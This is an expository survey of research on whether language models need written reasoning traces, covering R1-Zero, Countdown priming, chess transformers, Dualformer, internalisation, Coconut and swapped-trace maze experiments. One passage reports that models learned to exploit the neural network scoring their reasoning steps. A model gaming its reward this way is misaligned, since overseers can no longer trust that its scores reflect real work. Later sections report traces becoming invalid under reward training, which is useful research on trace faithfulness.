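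Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had given it no traces to imitate at this stage. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length after step 8,200, which produced a jump in both length and accuracy, so part of the late growth depended on the higher limit.

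R1-Zero is the main evidence that two claims in this dispute can be separated: that a model must train on supplied traces, and that it must write a trace when it answers. The first claim looks too strong, because R1-Zero learned to write long, useful derivations without step supervision. But R1-Zero provides little evidence about the second, because DeepSeek left the content of the trace free but still pushed the model to write one. The prompt told the model to set out its reasoning before the answer, and a separate reward, with the same weight as the one for accuracy, encouraged it to mark off the reasoning in the required format.

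DeepSeek did use supplied traces for its next model, R1. Because R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, DeepSeek collected thousands of more conversational examples to train R1. An early version scored only 59.0% on the AIME. After further training, including more reinforcement learning, the finished model scored 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. The later stages improved instruction following and general writing far more than competition mathematics.

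A stronger objection is that reinforcement learning may select among kinds of reasoning that the model learned in pretraining and already produced occasionally. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, with many reasoning traces, and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To address this, DeepSeek ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This makes it unlikely that the method works only by drawing out traces copied from o1. It doesn't rule out the influence of textbooks, forum discussions and other human reasoning, which are in the pretraining data of any model trained on the web.

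Model size also mattered. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their outputs got longer. DeepSeek later trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0%. A model of the same size scored 72.6% after imitating outputs from R1, which were part of a set of 800,000 examples. Imitating good traces therefore worked much better for a smaller model than discovering them, although the traces came from a model that had itself learned largely through rewards.

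DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the neural network that scored the steps. Checking only the answer avoids these problems, but it restricts the method to questions whose answers can be checked reliably.

### What a model needs before rewards can help

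If reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already does, models that start with different behaviors should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a clear example in Countdown. They trained two pretrained 3-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2, for 250 steps, rewarding correct answers. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

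The researchers had another language model count four behaviours in the outputs: checking intermediate results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking. Later in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on whether a result was too high or too low and just tried one combination after another, so the useful habit was the search, and the commentary was partly unnecessary.

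A correlation across two models is weak evidence, so the researchers changed Llama's behaviour. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to solve Countdown problems while displaying chosen behaviours, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the resulting traces before reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen or more when the traces contained backtracking. When the traces displayed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the other two.

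They also primed Llama with traces that displayed the same behaviours but ended in wrong solutions. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as the version primed with correct solutions. In two controls, they primed Llama with empty traces or with placeholder tokens, matched in length to the real traces, and it stayed at roughly 30–35% in both. Longer output was therefore not enough. Llama benefited from examples of trying something, noticing that it failed and trying something else, even when those examples ended in a wrong answer.

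These traces were wrong only in a limited sense. A failed Countdown search can still consist of correct arithmetic on the right numbers, and these traces, unlike swapped ones, were attempts at the problems they accompanied. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found something similar when they primed a Qwen model with its own failed attempts at a range of puzzles. But when they shuffled traces between problems, reinforcement learning then made almost no progress.

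The demonstrations don't have to come from the test task, either. Gandhi and colleagues found that checking and backtracking were infrequent even in collections of mathematical web pages. They selected pages rich in the four behaviours, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this material. After the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama matched Qwen. A control set of mathematical pages with little of this behaviour produced only limited improvement.

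Together, these experiments considerably narrow the disagreement. A thousand imperfect examples were enough for the model to then improve through reward, far fewer than hundreds of thousands of search traces. But Llama did need some examples, at least within 250 steps of training.

### When every attempt fails

A simpler reason why rewards can be insufficient is that the model may never produce a correct answer. Cai and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Sudoku with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which initially solved none of their puzzles. Their reward gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and the average reward stayed at 0.1. The model had learned to format its answers but never found a solution to reinforce, so it also had no successful traces of its own to use for priming.

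Training on synthetic traces overcame this. Cai and colleagues used search programs to produce solutions with a chosen number of detours, each followed by a return to the last valid state. They fine-tuned models on these solutions before reinforcement learning. The table shows final accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Arc 1D is a puzzle in which the player infers the rule that turns one row of symbols into another.

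| Detours in each supplied trace | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

The best number of detours grew with the difficulty of the search, which fits Qin and colleagues' depth-based explanation. Detours did not help on Arc 1D. The Sudoku results were unstable, however. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 28.9% with five detours but scored zero with one or ten. Even traces without detours were enough for the 7-billion-parameter model to start learning, so some of the benefit came simply from seeing worked solutions.

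Including easier problems in the training set can also give a model its first successes, without supplying traces. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that in a simple setting this can determine whether the model learns or fails. The model receives the links of two separate chains in scrambled order and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. It may write any sequence of points on the way. The reward depends only on which end it reaches.

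At the start of training, the model wanders. It has a slight preference for following links forwards, but it sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. After a jump that changes its distance from the end by at least two links, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the chance of at least one such jump, and $\bar{S}$ is the chance of finishing correctly without one, the chance of success is

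$$S = (1-h)\,\bar{S} + \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of making a jump at each step. Its chance of avoiding jumps altogether is 64% over two steps, but only about 0.1% over 30. The reward on a long problem is therefore almost a coin toss. It carries hardly any information about whether following a link forwards was a good idea, while the reward on a short problem carries a lot.

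Ran-Milo and colleagues show that if enough training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the links one by one in time polynomial in the chain's length. It can then do so from any starting point. If every training problem starts far from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for an exponentially long time. The proof covers a one-layer network with simplified attention and assumes the initial preference for moving forwards, so the model must already have some competence for the reward to strengthen.

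Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern on systems of arithmetic equations. When trained only on the hardest problems, at level 15 of the researchers' difficulty scale, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture of levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, although it included no problem as hard as the test. In a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions first traced the chain back from the question and then calculated the values in order. Nobody had demonstrated this procedure during the reinforcement learning, and the reward did not favour it over a longer route to the same answer.

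This strengthens the case against supplied derivations for tasks that come in graded sizes, such as Countdown and Sudoku, where training can start with easier puzzles. The Sudoku failure that Cai and colleagues observed may therefore be due as much to a lack of easy problems as to a lack of demonstrations, though they did not test this.

### Chess without written steps

Chess allows a more radical test, in which the training data contain no derivations and the network writes none when it plays. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million online games and used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move separately and picks the one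 with the highest score, without looking further ahead.

The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorization can't explain the puzzle result. Its rating against other programs was lower, at 2299. It also needed some help to finish games, because it could drift between plans when several moves all looked almost certain to win. In those cases, the researchers had Stockfish confirm that the position was winning and choose the move.

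The obvious objection is that Stockfish found its estimates by searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero, describes Ruoss and colleagues' work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Labelling the positions took Stockfish the equivalent of about 8,864 days on a single processor. Ruoss and colleagues accept that their method needs a strong program to supply the labels and is unlikely to outperform that program by much.

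Leela's networks learn without an outside expert. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one that plays at grandmaster level from a single forward pass and learned by playing against itself. But those training games used tree search to choose moves, so search still shaped what the network learned. In both cases, the network learned from the conclusions of a search without a record of its steps. Both networks learned to play well without written derivations, but neither had to discover good moves from game results alone.

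## The view that traces are needed in training but not in answering

A less radical proposal than the chess experiments is to train a model on the steps and then have it answer without writing them. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) observe that a trace gives the network intermediate results to learn from during training and serves as a scratchpad at test time. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for a trace in ordinary language.) They argue that the network's internal states can replace the scratchpad, so traces would be needed only for training.

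Researchers often describe the two ways of answering using dual-process theory from psychology. The theory, which Daniel Kahneman popularised, distinguishes a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, deliberate System 2. Learner drivers, for example, think about every pedal until experience makes the movements automatic. For a language model, "System 1" means answering without a written trace, and "System 2" means writing one first. The analogy is limited because the same network runs the same kind of forward pass in both cases.

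### Dualformer

Su and colleagues built Dualformer to work in both modes. They kept the mazes, trace format and network design from Searchformer, but varied how much of each trace the model saw. Each time a maze came up in training, the software randomly picked one of five versions of its trace. The last column below shows these versions for the nine-cell maze described earlier.

| Version | Chance of use | What it leaves out | Trace tokens left |
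|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.45 | Nothing | 45 |
| Level 1 | 1/6 | All "close" lines | 25 |
| Level 2 | 1/6 | The costs as well | 15 |
| Level 3 | 1/6 | A random 30% of "create" lines as well | 9 or 12 |
| Level 4 | 0.05 | The whole trace | 0 |

At level 2, the nine-cell trace shrinks to a list of the cells that A* reached:

```
create 0 2
create 0 1
create 0 0
create 1 1
create 1 0
```

The list no longer records which cells A* examined or their cost values, so the model has to do without that information or work it out internally. Level 3 also removes some of the cells. Because the software draws a new version of the trace each time, the model may see the same maze with a full trace in one batch and only part of it in another.

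At test time, the user can select the mode by adding the first word of a plan or a trace after the description of the maze. If the user adds "plan", the model outputs the path without a trace, which Su and colleagues call fast mode. If the user adds "create", the model outputs a trace and then a path (slow mode). If the user adds neither, the model selects the mode (automatic mode).

The table gives results for 1,000 unseen 30×30 mazes. All the models had 15 million parameters and trained on 100,000 mazes.

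| Model | Optimal path in at least 1 of 64 attempts | In at least 3 of 64 | Average trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 30.0% | 26.0% | None |
| Dualformer, fast mode | 80.0% | 66.0% | None |
| Trained on full traces | 93.3% | 82.4% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer, slow mode | 97.6% | 93.2% | 854 |
| Dualformer, automatic mode | 96.6% | 92.1% | 617 |

Su and colleagues report that slow mode saved 45.5% of the reasoning steps, although the average lengths in the table give 44.5%. Automatic mode saved 59.9%. The model wrote traces more often for mazes that were larger or had more walls. But this count included only attempts that reached the goal, so the pattern may partly reflect fast attempts failing more often on hard mazes.

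These percentages don't measure the accuracy of a single answer, and fast mode's score drops by 14 points when the test requires three successes in 64 attempts. The percentages also tend to be higher for models whose attempts vary more. Dualformer's 64 fast attempts contained about 18 different correct paths on average, while the solution-only model's contained fewer than two. The 50-point gap between the two models may therefore overstate the difference in how often one attempt succeeds.

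### What carries over from traces to direct answers

That gap is still the best evidence for this view. Both models write only the path, and they have the same size and training mazes. All of the solution-only model's training examples showed direct answering, compared with about one in twenty of Dualformer's, yet Dualformer was much better at answering directly. Something it learned from the traces must have carried over. A plausible explanation is that predicting which cells A* will reach forces a network to work out which cells connect to which, and finding a path requires the same information.

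Su and colleagues also tried a simpler recipe that mixed full traces with items that had no trace, without any partial versions. The share of items with no trace made a large difference to fast mode on 30×30 mazes:

| Training items with no trace | Optimal path in at least 1 of 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 55.4% |
| 40% | 43.4% |
| 80% | 38.0% |
| 100% (solution-only) | 30.0% |

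The 10% mixture came within about three points of Dualformer, so most of the benefit came from the full traces and relatively little from the graded dropping. Raising the share of direct examples above 10% mostly made the model worse at answering directly, because each direct example replaced a trace.

This doesn't show that training without traces must fail. With 100,000 mazes, the experiment falls in the range where Lehnert and colleagues had found solution-only models well behind, and they found that more data narrowed the gap. Where the solution-only model was already good, there was also less to gain. On Sokoban it found an optimal plan for 86.8% of puzzles, and Dualformer's fast and slow modes both reached about 95%. (The published fast-mode figures are 97.3% solved optimally but only 94.8% solved at all, which is impossible, so the two were probably swapped.)

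In ordinary language the effect was much smaller. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on detailed solutions to competition mathematics problems, randomly leaving out individual steps. Mistral's direct answers improved from 9.6% to at most 11.8% correct, and Llama's from 13.1% to 13.8%. With written steps the same models reached 18.6% and 20.5%. The baseline training already included full solutions, so the experiment measures only the effect of leaving steps out.

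### Training on partial traces

Dualformer's slow mode also beat the model trained only on full traces, which suggests that training traces can have gaps. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, tested this on much larger models. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with long traces from a reasoning model, keeping different parts of each trace. The scores below are averages across three mathematics and science benchmarks.

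| Part of the trace kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 73.51% |
| Beginning only | 73.67% |
| End only | 71.83% |
| Beginning and end | 75.19% |

The middle of these traces often consisted of repeated checks and detours. When Hwang and colleagues deleted a section of a trace and had a model answer from the rest, deleting the middle changed the answer least. They suggest that a pretrained model can fill in the missing part from what it already knows. The advantage is small, though, and most of it comes from the 2024 AIME, where the score rose from 64.44% to 68.89%, a gain of little more than one problem out of 30. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on a larger dataset, gained between one and two points on average.

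Small models can also benefit from skipping steps of the trace in training. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) studied networks with about a million parameters. In one task, the network receives a string of nested brackets and must find the path to the most deeply nested pair. Each step of the trace deletes one irrelevant pair until only the answer remains. Randomly skipping 15% of these steps in training raised accuracy on unseen depths. On depths greater than any in training, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 66.7%. On the other task, which has shorter traces, skipping steps sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

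In both studies the models still wrote a trace before answering. The results therefore count against the idea that training traces must be complete, but they don't show that a model can answer without writing a trace.

### Separate planners for easy and hard parts

Another option is to keep the two modes separate. *System-1.x* (Saha, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes one base model into three components: a fast planner that writes only the plan, a slow planner that searches first, and a controller that divides the problem between them. The user sets a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the work goes to the slow planner.

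To train the controller, Saha and colleagues ranked example problems by estimated difficulty, such as the number of obstacles in a maze. They assigned the easiest fraction $1-x$ of the problems to the fast planner alone. In each remaining problem, they assigned the hardest continuous fraction $x$ of the plan to the slow planner and the rest to the fast one. For example, if $x$ is 0.5 and the plan has eight moves, the slow planner gets the hardest run of four consecutive moves.

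This saves a lot of writing, since a full search for an eight-move path in a 5×5 maze took the slow planner about 1,500 tokens. With a fixed limit on the number of states explored, the combined system produced up to 33% more valid plans than the alternatives on mazes and Blocksworld. The fast planner was trained only on problems and plans, without search traces, so System-1.x shows the value of searching only where needed but doesn't test whether training on traces improves direct answers.

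### Internalisation

Internalisation goes further than Dualformer by taking a model that writes its steps and training it until it no longer does. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, introduced a version with three stages, after first training a "teacher" network to write the steps:

1. A "student" network learns to produce the answer from some of the teacher's internal states. It receives one state per layer, with higher layers taken from later points in the teacher's trace.
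2. An "emulator" network learns to predict those states from the problem alone.
3. The emulator and the student train together on final answers, without the teacher.

With this method, GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, multiplied two five-digit numbers with 96% accuracy, compared with 2% after ordinary training on answers. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, it reached 22%, compared with 17% after ordinary training on answers and 44% with written steps. After the third stage, the emulator's predictions no longer corresponded to readable steps. The combined network had evidently moved away from the teacher's procedure, and this helped, since accuracy in a validation test was only 9.4% before that stage.

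Deng, Choi and Shieber's later method, stepwise internalisation, raised the accuracy of the smaller, 12-layer GPT-2 on five-digit multiplication from 10% to 95%. The number of layers therefore can't have been the main obstacle, although the earlier score had seemed to suggest that a network needs enough layers to carry out the steps internally.

The method needs no teacher. It removes the trace a little at a time, starting from the left. To multiply 12 by 34, for instance, the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360. The digits run backwards, which makes carrying easier:

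```
Full trace:  2 1 × 4 3 =  8 4 + 0 6 3  =  8 0 4
1 removed:   2 1 × 4 3 =    4 + 0 6 3  =  8 0 4
2 removed:   2 1 × 4 3 =      + 0 6 3  =  8 0 4
...
6 removed:   2 1 × 4 3 =               =  8 0 4
```

For a problem $x$ with trace $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and answer $y$, training with $s$ tokens removed lowers the loss

$$L_s = -\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

The network has to absorb only a small amount of extra work at each removal. In the main experiments, the schedule removed eight tokens per pass through the training data, so removing the whole 246-token trace for nine-digit multiplication took about 31 passes. Training failed in a test on seven-digit numbers when the schedule removed 16 tokens per pass, and removing tokens from the right-hand end of the trace first also did much worse. Deng and colleagues think early steps are easier to absorb because the network can spread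 the work over all the positions in the problem.

| Task | Model | Trained on answers only | Internalised | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9×9-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |

On nine-digit multiplication, the internalised model was nearly as accurate as one that wrote out its steps, and it answered 11 times as fast. Internalisation worked much less well on word problems. Phi-3 was the best of these models when it wrote out its steps, but it lost almost all of that advantage after internalisation. Word problems may be harder to internalise because they call for different calculations each time, while multiplication follows one fixed procedure.

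Training was also unstable. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, one learned the task and the other failed. At eleven digits, the model couldn't learn to answer without any written steps. With only part of the trace removed, it still got more than 70% of answers right and ran four times as fast as it did when writing out every step.

Even for multiplication, traces may not be necessary in training. Deng and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer examples, without writing intermediate steps. Mixing shorter and longer examples also helped reinforcement learning in Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments. Deng and colleagues' own method worked without such a mixture but needed the intermediate steps in training.

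### Why steps can make a direct answer learnable

The usual explanation is that intermediate steps can help a model learn a general procedure, and *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) repeats it. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for the parity problem in *Learning through Internalization*.

The model receives a string of bits and must say whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd, without being told which ones. Suppose the string is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 and the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 8. All three hold a 1, so the count is odd and the answer is 1. This is hard to learn from answers alone because, on random strings, a learner that has found positions 2 and 5 but not 8 still predicts no better than chance, so nothing indicates that it is getting closer.

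A trace of running parities removes the difficulty. In the example, the trace is 1, 0, 1. The first entry depends only on position 2, the second on the first entry and position 5, and the third on the second entry and position 8. The model therefore has to find only one new position at a time.

The same thing happens when the steps disappear. After losing the first entry, the model must compute the second from the string alone, but it has already learned to use position 2 and only needs to add position 5. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that training on this schedule produces a network that computes the correct parity of every possible string in a single forward pass, and that the training takes time polynomial in the string's length. Learning parity directly is hard for a broad class of methods that resemble gradient-based training. The proof uses a simplified one-layer network with a built-in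 rule for combining bits, so the network has to learn only which positions to read.

In experiments without that simplification, internalisation weakened generalisation. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small networks to add sequences of 15 to 25 numbers and report the remainder after dividing the total by some $n$. Training on answers alone failed, but training on running totals succeeded, even when the networks were tested on sequences whose totals followed a different distribution from those in training. Internalised networks often did well on ordinary sequences, but far fewer of them coped with the unfamiliar ones. In the plotted runs, accuracy on unfamiliar sequences fell as training removed more of the trace.

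Even one-layer networks could internalise the task, and for a fixed number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones. A model that internalises the task may therefore have learned a shortcut that works on the training distribution, rather than carrying out the written steps layer by layer. Such a shortcut would explain why the model fails outside that distribution.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a network on traces of every length at once, instead of removing them gradually, and gave it a hint about how long the answer should be. The network could either answer directly or write out the full trace, much like Dualformer. When it wrote the full trace, it handled unfamiliar sequences better than the network trained with gradual removal. Users who need reliability on unusual problems therefore have a reason to keep the written mode, even if the direct mode does well on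 ordinary tests.

### Coconut and continuous thoughts

Models that have internalised their reasoning lose the extra forward passes that written tokens provide. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps these passes without writing words. The method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the list of numbers from the network's final layer directly into the next pass instead of using it to choose a token. Each such list, called a continuous thought, can carry more information than a single token, and the model doesn't have to commit to one word.

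Coconut still learns from written steps, on a schedule modelled on stepwise internalisation. The model first trains on full traces. At stage $k$, continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, with $c$ thoughts for each step. For GSM8K, $c$ was 2, and after three such stages a final stage removed any remaining written steps. The other main test was ProsQA, a set of logic questions that Hao and colleagues designed to require planning. Each question gives statements linking invented categories, such as "every lempus is a rorpus", and the model must find the chain that leads to the right conclusion. For ProsQA, $c$ was 1 and training had six stages.

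All the models below started from GPT-2:

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, no continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

The last row matters most for this view. When trained without the written steps to guide it, the model did no better with continuous thoughts than without them, so the extra passes alone were not enough. Hao and colleagues conclude that models still need guidance to learn this kind of reasoning.

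The ProsQA column supports continuous thoughts less clearly than it seems to. Hao and colleagues argue that a thought can hold several possible next steps at once, as in a breadth-first search. When they made the model switch back to words after one thought, it gave its highest probability, 33%, to one branch. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to a category on a different branch, so it had not settled on the first. But the version with no continuous thoughts scored almost as well as the full method, so the gradual removal of written steps accounts for most of the improvement. The written-steps model is also a weak comparison, because its chains set out a single path and it seldom backtracked when that path went wrong. On GSM8K, by contrast, the continuous thoughts added more than 12 points, though Coconut remained well behind written steps.

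Yerram, He and Choi (2026) tested how well continuous chain-of-thought methods perform with longer traces in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*. They compared two successors to Coconut with ordinary training on written steps. CODI trains the network to match the internal state that a trace-writing model reaches just before it answers. C-MTP, their own method, trains each continuous thought to stand for a short run of tokens from the written trace. Both stayed competitive when the training traces were bare equations of about 25 tokens or short explanations of about 62. With realistic traces, which averaged about 350 tokens, their accuracy fell to roughly 35% of what the same model achieved by writing its steps.

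The realistic traces also came from competition mathematics, which is harder than the school arithmetic behind the other traces, so length may not be the only cause. Yerram and colleagues conclude that continuous reasoning looks more useful than it is because most tests of it use short, tidy traces.

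## The view that a trace helps without a correct meaning

Research on internalisation and continuous thoughts assumes that written steps contain something useful for a model to learn. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University accepts that traces raise accuracy, but doubts that they do so by stating a correct derivation. The steps may be readable only because the model imitates the human writing in its training data, and steps that make no sense to a reader may help as much as readable ones.

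The group's main experiment, *Beyond Semantics*, tests this idea with small models, mazes and A* traces.

### A checker for every step

Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, but cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They initialized these randomly, so the model started with no learned information about mazes or search. They trained one model on 500,000 mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm and another on 500,000 made in the style of Searchformer's. Each maze came with its A* trace and the resulting path.

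The tests used 1,000 new 30×30 mazes from each of five generators:

- **Wilson's algorithm** connects cells by random walks and erases any loops, so that every loop-free maze is equally likely.
- **Kruskal's algorithm** removes walls at random between regions that are not yet connected. Its mazes are also loop-free, with many short dead ends.
- **Randomised depth-first search** carves a path until it gets stuck and then backs up, which produces long corridors without loops.
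- **Drunkard's Walk** carves open caves, with loops, by wandering at random through solid wall.
- **Searchformer-style generation** turns a random 30% to 50% of the cells into walls. Loops can occur.

The program that checks the traces can report seven errors, illustrated here with the nine-cell maze from earlier:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unreadable line | A "create" line with a coordinate missing |
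| Wall | Creating (1,2), which is a wall |
| Invalid neighbour | Creating (0,0) straight after closing (0,2), two cells away |
| Already closed | Closing (0,1) a second time |
| Not on the open list | Closing (2,1), which never joined the list |
| Plan doesn't match trace | The trace reaches the goal through the corner, but the plan goes through the centre |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends before closing (1,0) |

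None of the seven errors is a wrong cost or a cell closed in the wrong order. A valid trace is therefore a legal search that leads to the plan, but not necessarily an exact run of A*.

### Correct plans after invalid traces

When the Wilson-trained model found a correct path, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time on new Wilson mazes and 92.0% of the time on depth-first mazes. For the Searchformer-style model on its own kind of maze, the figure was 81.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues also re-checked the original Searchformer models and found many correct plans with invalid traces.

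The link between valid traces and correct plans weakened on harder problems. A model trained on A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes that needed traces of that length, and 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. It solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those correct plans had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm without its underlying mechanism.

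On familiar mazes, however, these figures show that the model mostly follows the procedure. A trace with hundreds of lines fails if even one line is wrong. If a trace has 300 lines and errors are independent, a pass rate of 81.1% implies about one error in every 1,400 lines.

The published error counts also imply that, across all five test sets, the Wilson-trained model reached a correct plan after fewer than 5% of its invalid traces, and the Searchformer-style model after about 10%. Invalid traces and incorrect plans occur together partly because unfamiliar mazes cause errors in both. Even so, this association is hard to reconcile with the "pronounced lack of correlation" that the researchers describe.

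### Training on traces from other mazes

The swapped traces provide much stronger evidence. Valmeekam and colleagues kept every maze and its correct path but shuffled the traces among the problems. For the nine-cell maze, with start (0,2) and goal (1,0), the model would train on a search from some other start to some other goal, around walls that aren't in this maze, followed by the correct path.

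The table shows how many mazes each model solved when the test mazes were of the same kind as those in training.

| Traces in training | Wilson mazes | Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None (solution-only) | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The swapped models never produced a valid trace. Their searches usually started at the wrong cell or ran into a wall, as a search of a different maze would.

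The large gap on Searchformer-style mazes remained when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting values (64.9% against 86.8%) and when they reshuffled the traces (86.4%). They report no such repeats for Wilson mazes, so the 3.4-point lead there is better treated as a tie. There is also no solution-only model, so we can't tell how much the swapped traces contributed to the 89.1%.

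The swapped models also did better on some unfamiliar mazes. With Wilson training, the swapped model solved 11.7% of the Drunkard's Walk caves and the correct-trace model solved none. With Searchformer-style training, the swapped model solved 95.4% of the caves and the correct-trace model solved 62.1%. But the two Wilson-trained models did about equally well on depth-first mazes, and neither solved more than 0.2% of the Searchformer-style mazes.

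One possible reason an irrelevant trace does better than a correct one, which the study doesn't test, is that a model trained on correct traces learns to read the path off the trace, so a mistake in the trace spoils the plan. A swapped trace contains no information about the current maze. Training can then improve the plan only by getting the model to work it out from the maze description, and errors in the trace do no harm. If this is right, a model trained on swapped traces finds its path by implicit reasoning, even though it writes a long trace first.

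### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them, matching or exceeding that of the model trained on correct traces. The model solved 64.7% of mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half, and 60.0% with three-quarters.

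They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. The curve is consistent with that, but it would also appear if the model learned two different ways of finding a path from correct and swapped traces. A mixed dataset would then provide fewer examples of each, and the model would have to learn when to rely on its trace. With half the traces swapped, 81.2% of the model's correct plans still came with valid traces, so it had not stopped searching the maze it was given.

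Reinforcement learning pulled accuracy and validity further apart. The researchers gave the models additional training with GRPO on 10,000 new problems:

| Model, tested on its own kind of maze | Correct plans before | After | Valid traces among correct plans before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
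| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is the most informative because that model had trained only on correct traces. Before GRPO, it produced a correct plan with an invalid trace on about 11% of the mazes. After GRPO, it did so on about 50%, an increase larger than its whole gain in accuracy. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't preserve valid derivations, even in a model that has learned to write them.

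It's less clear what replaced the valid traces. Across all the test sets, the share of traces whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. A trace that switches to another maze makes this error, but so does one that only omits a "create" line. Some of the invalid traces may therefore be abbreviated searches of the right maze.

### Trace length and difficulty

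In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used grids with no obstacles to test the common assumption that a longer trace means a model is working harder. A Wilson-trained model that solved 80% of ordinary Wilson mazes solved only 5 of 100 empty grids. On some of the easiest empty grids, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

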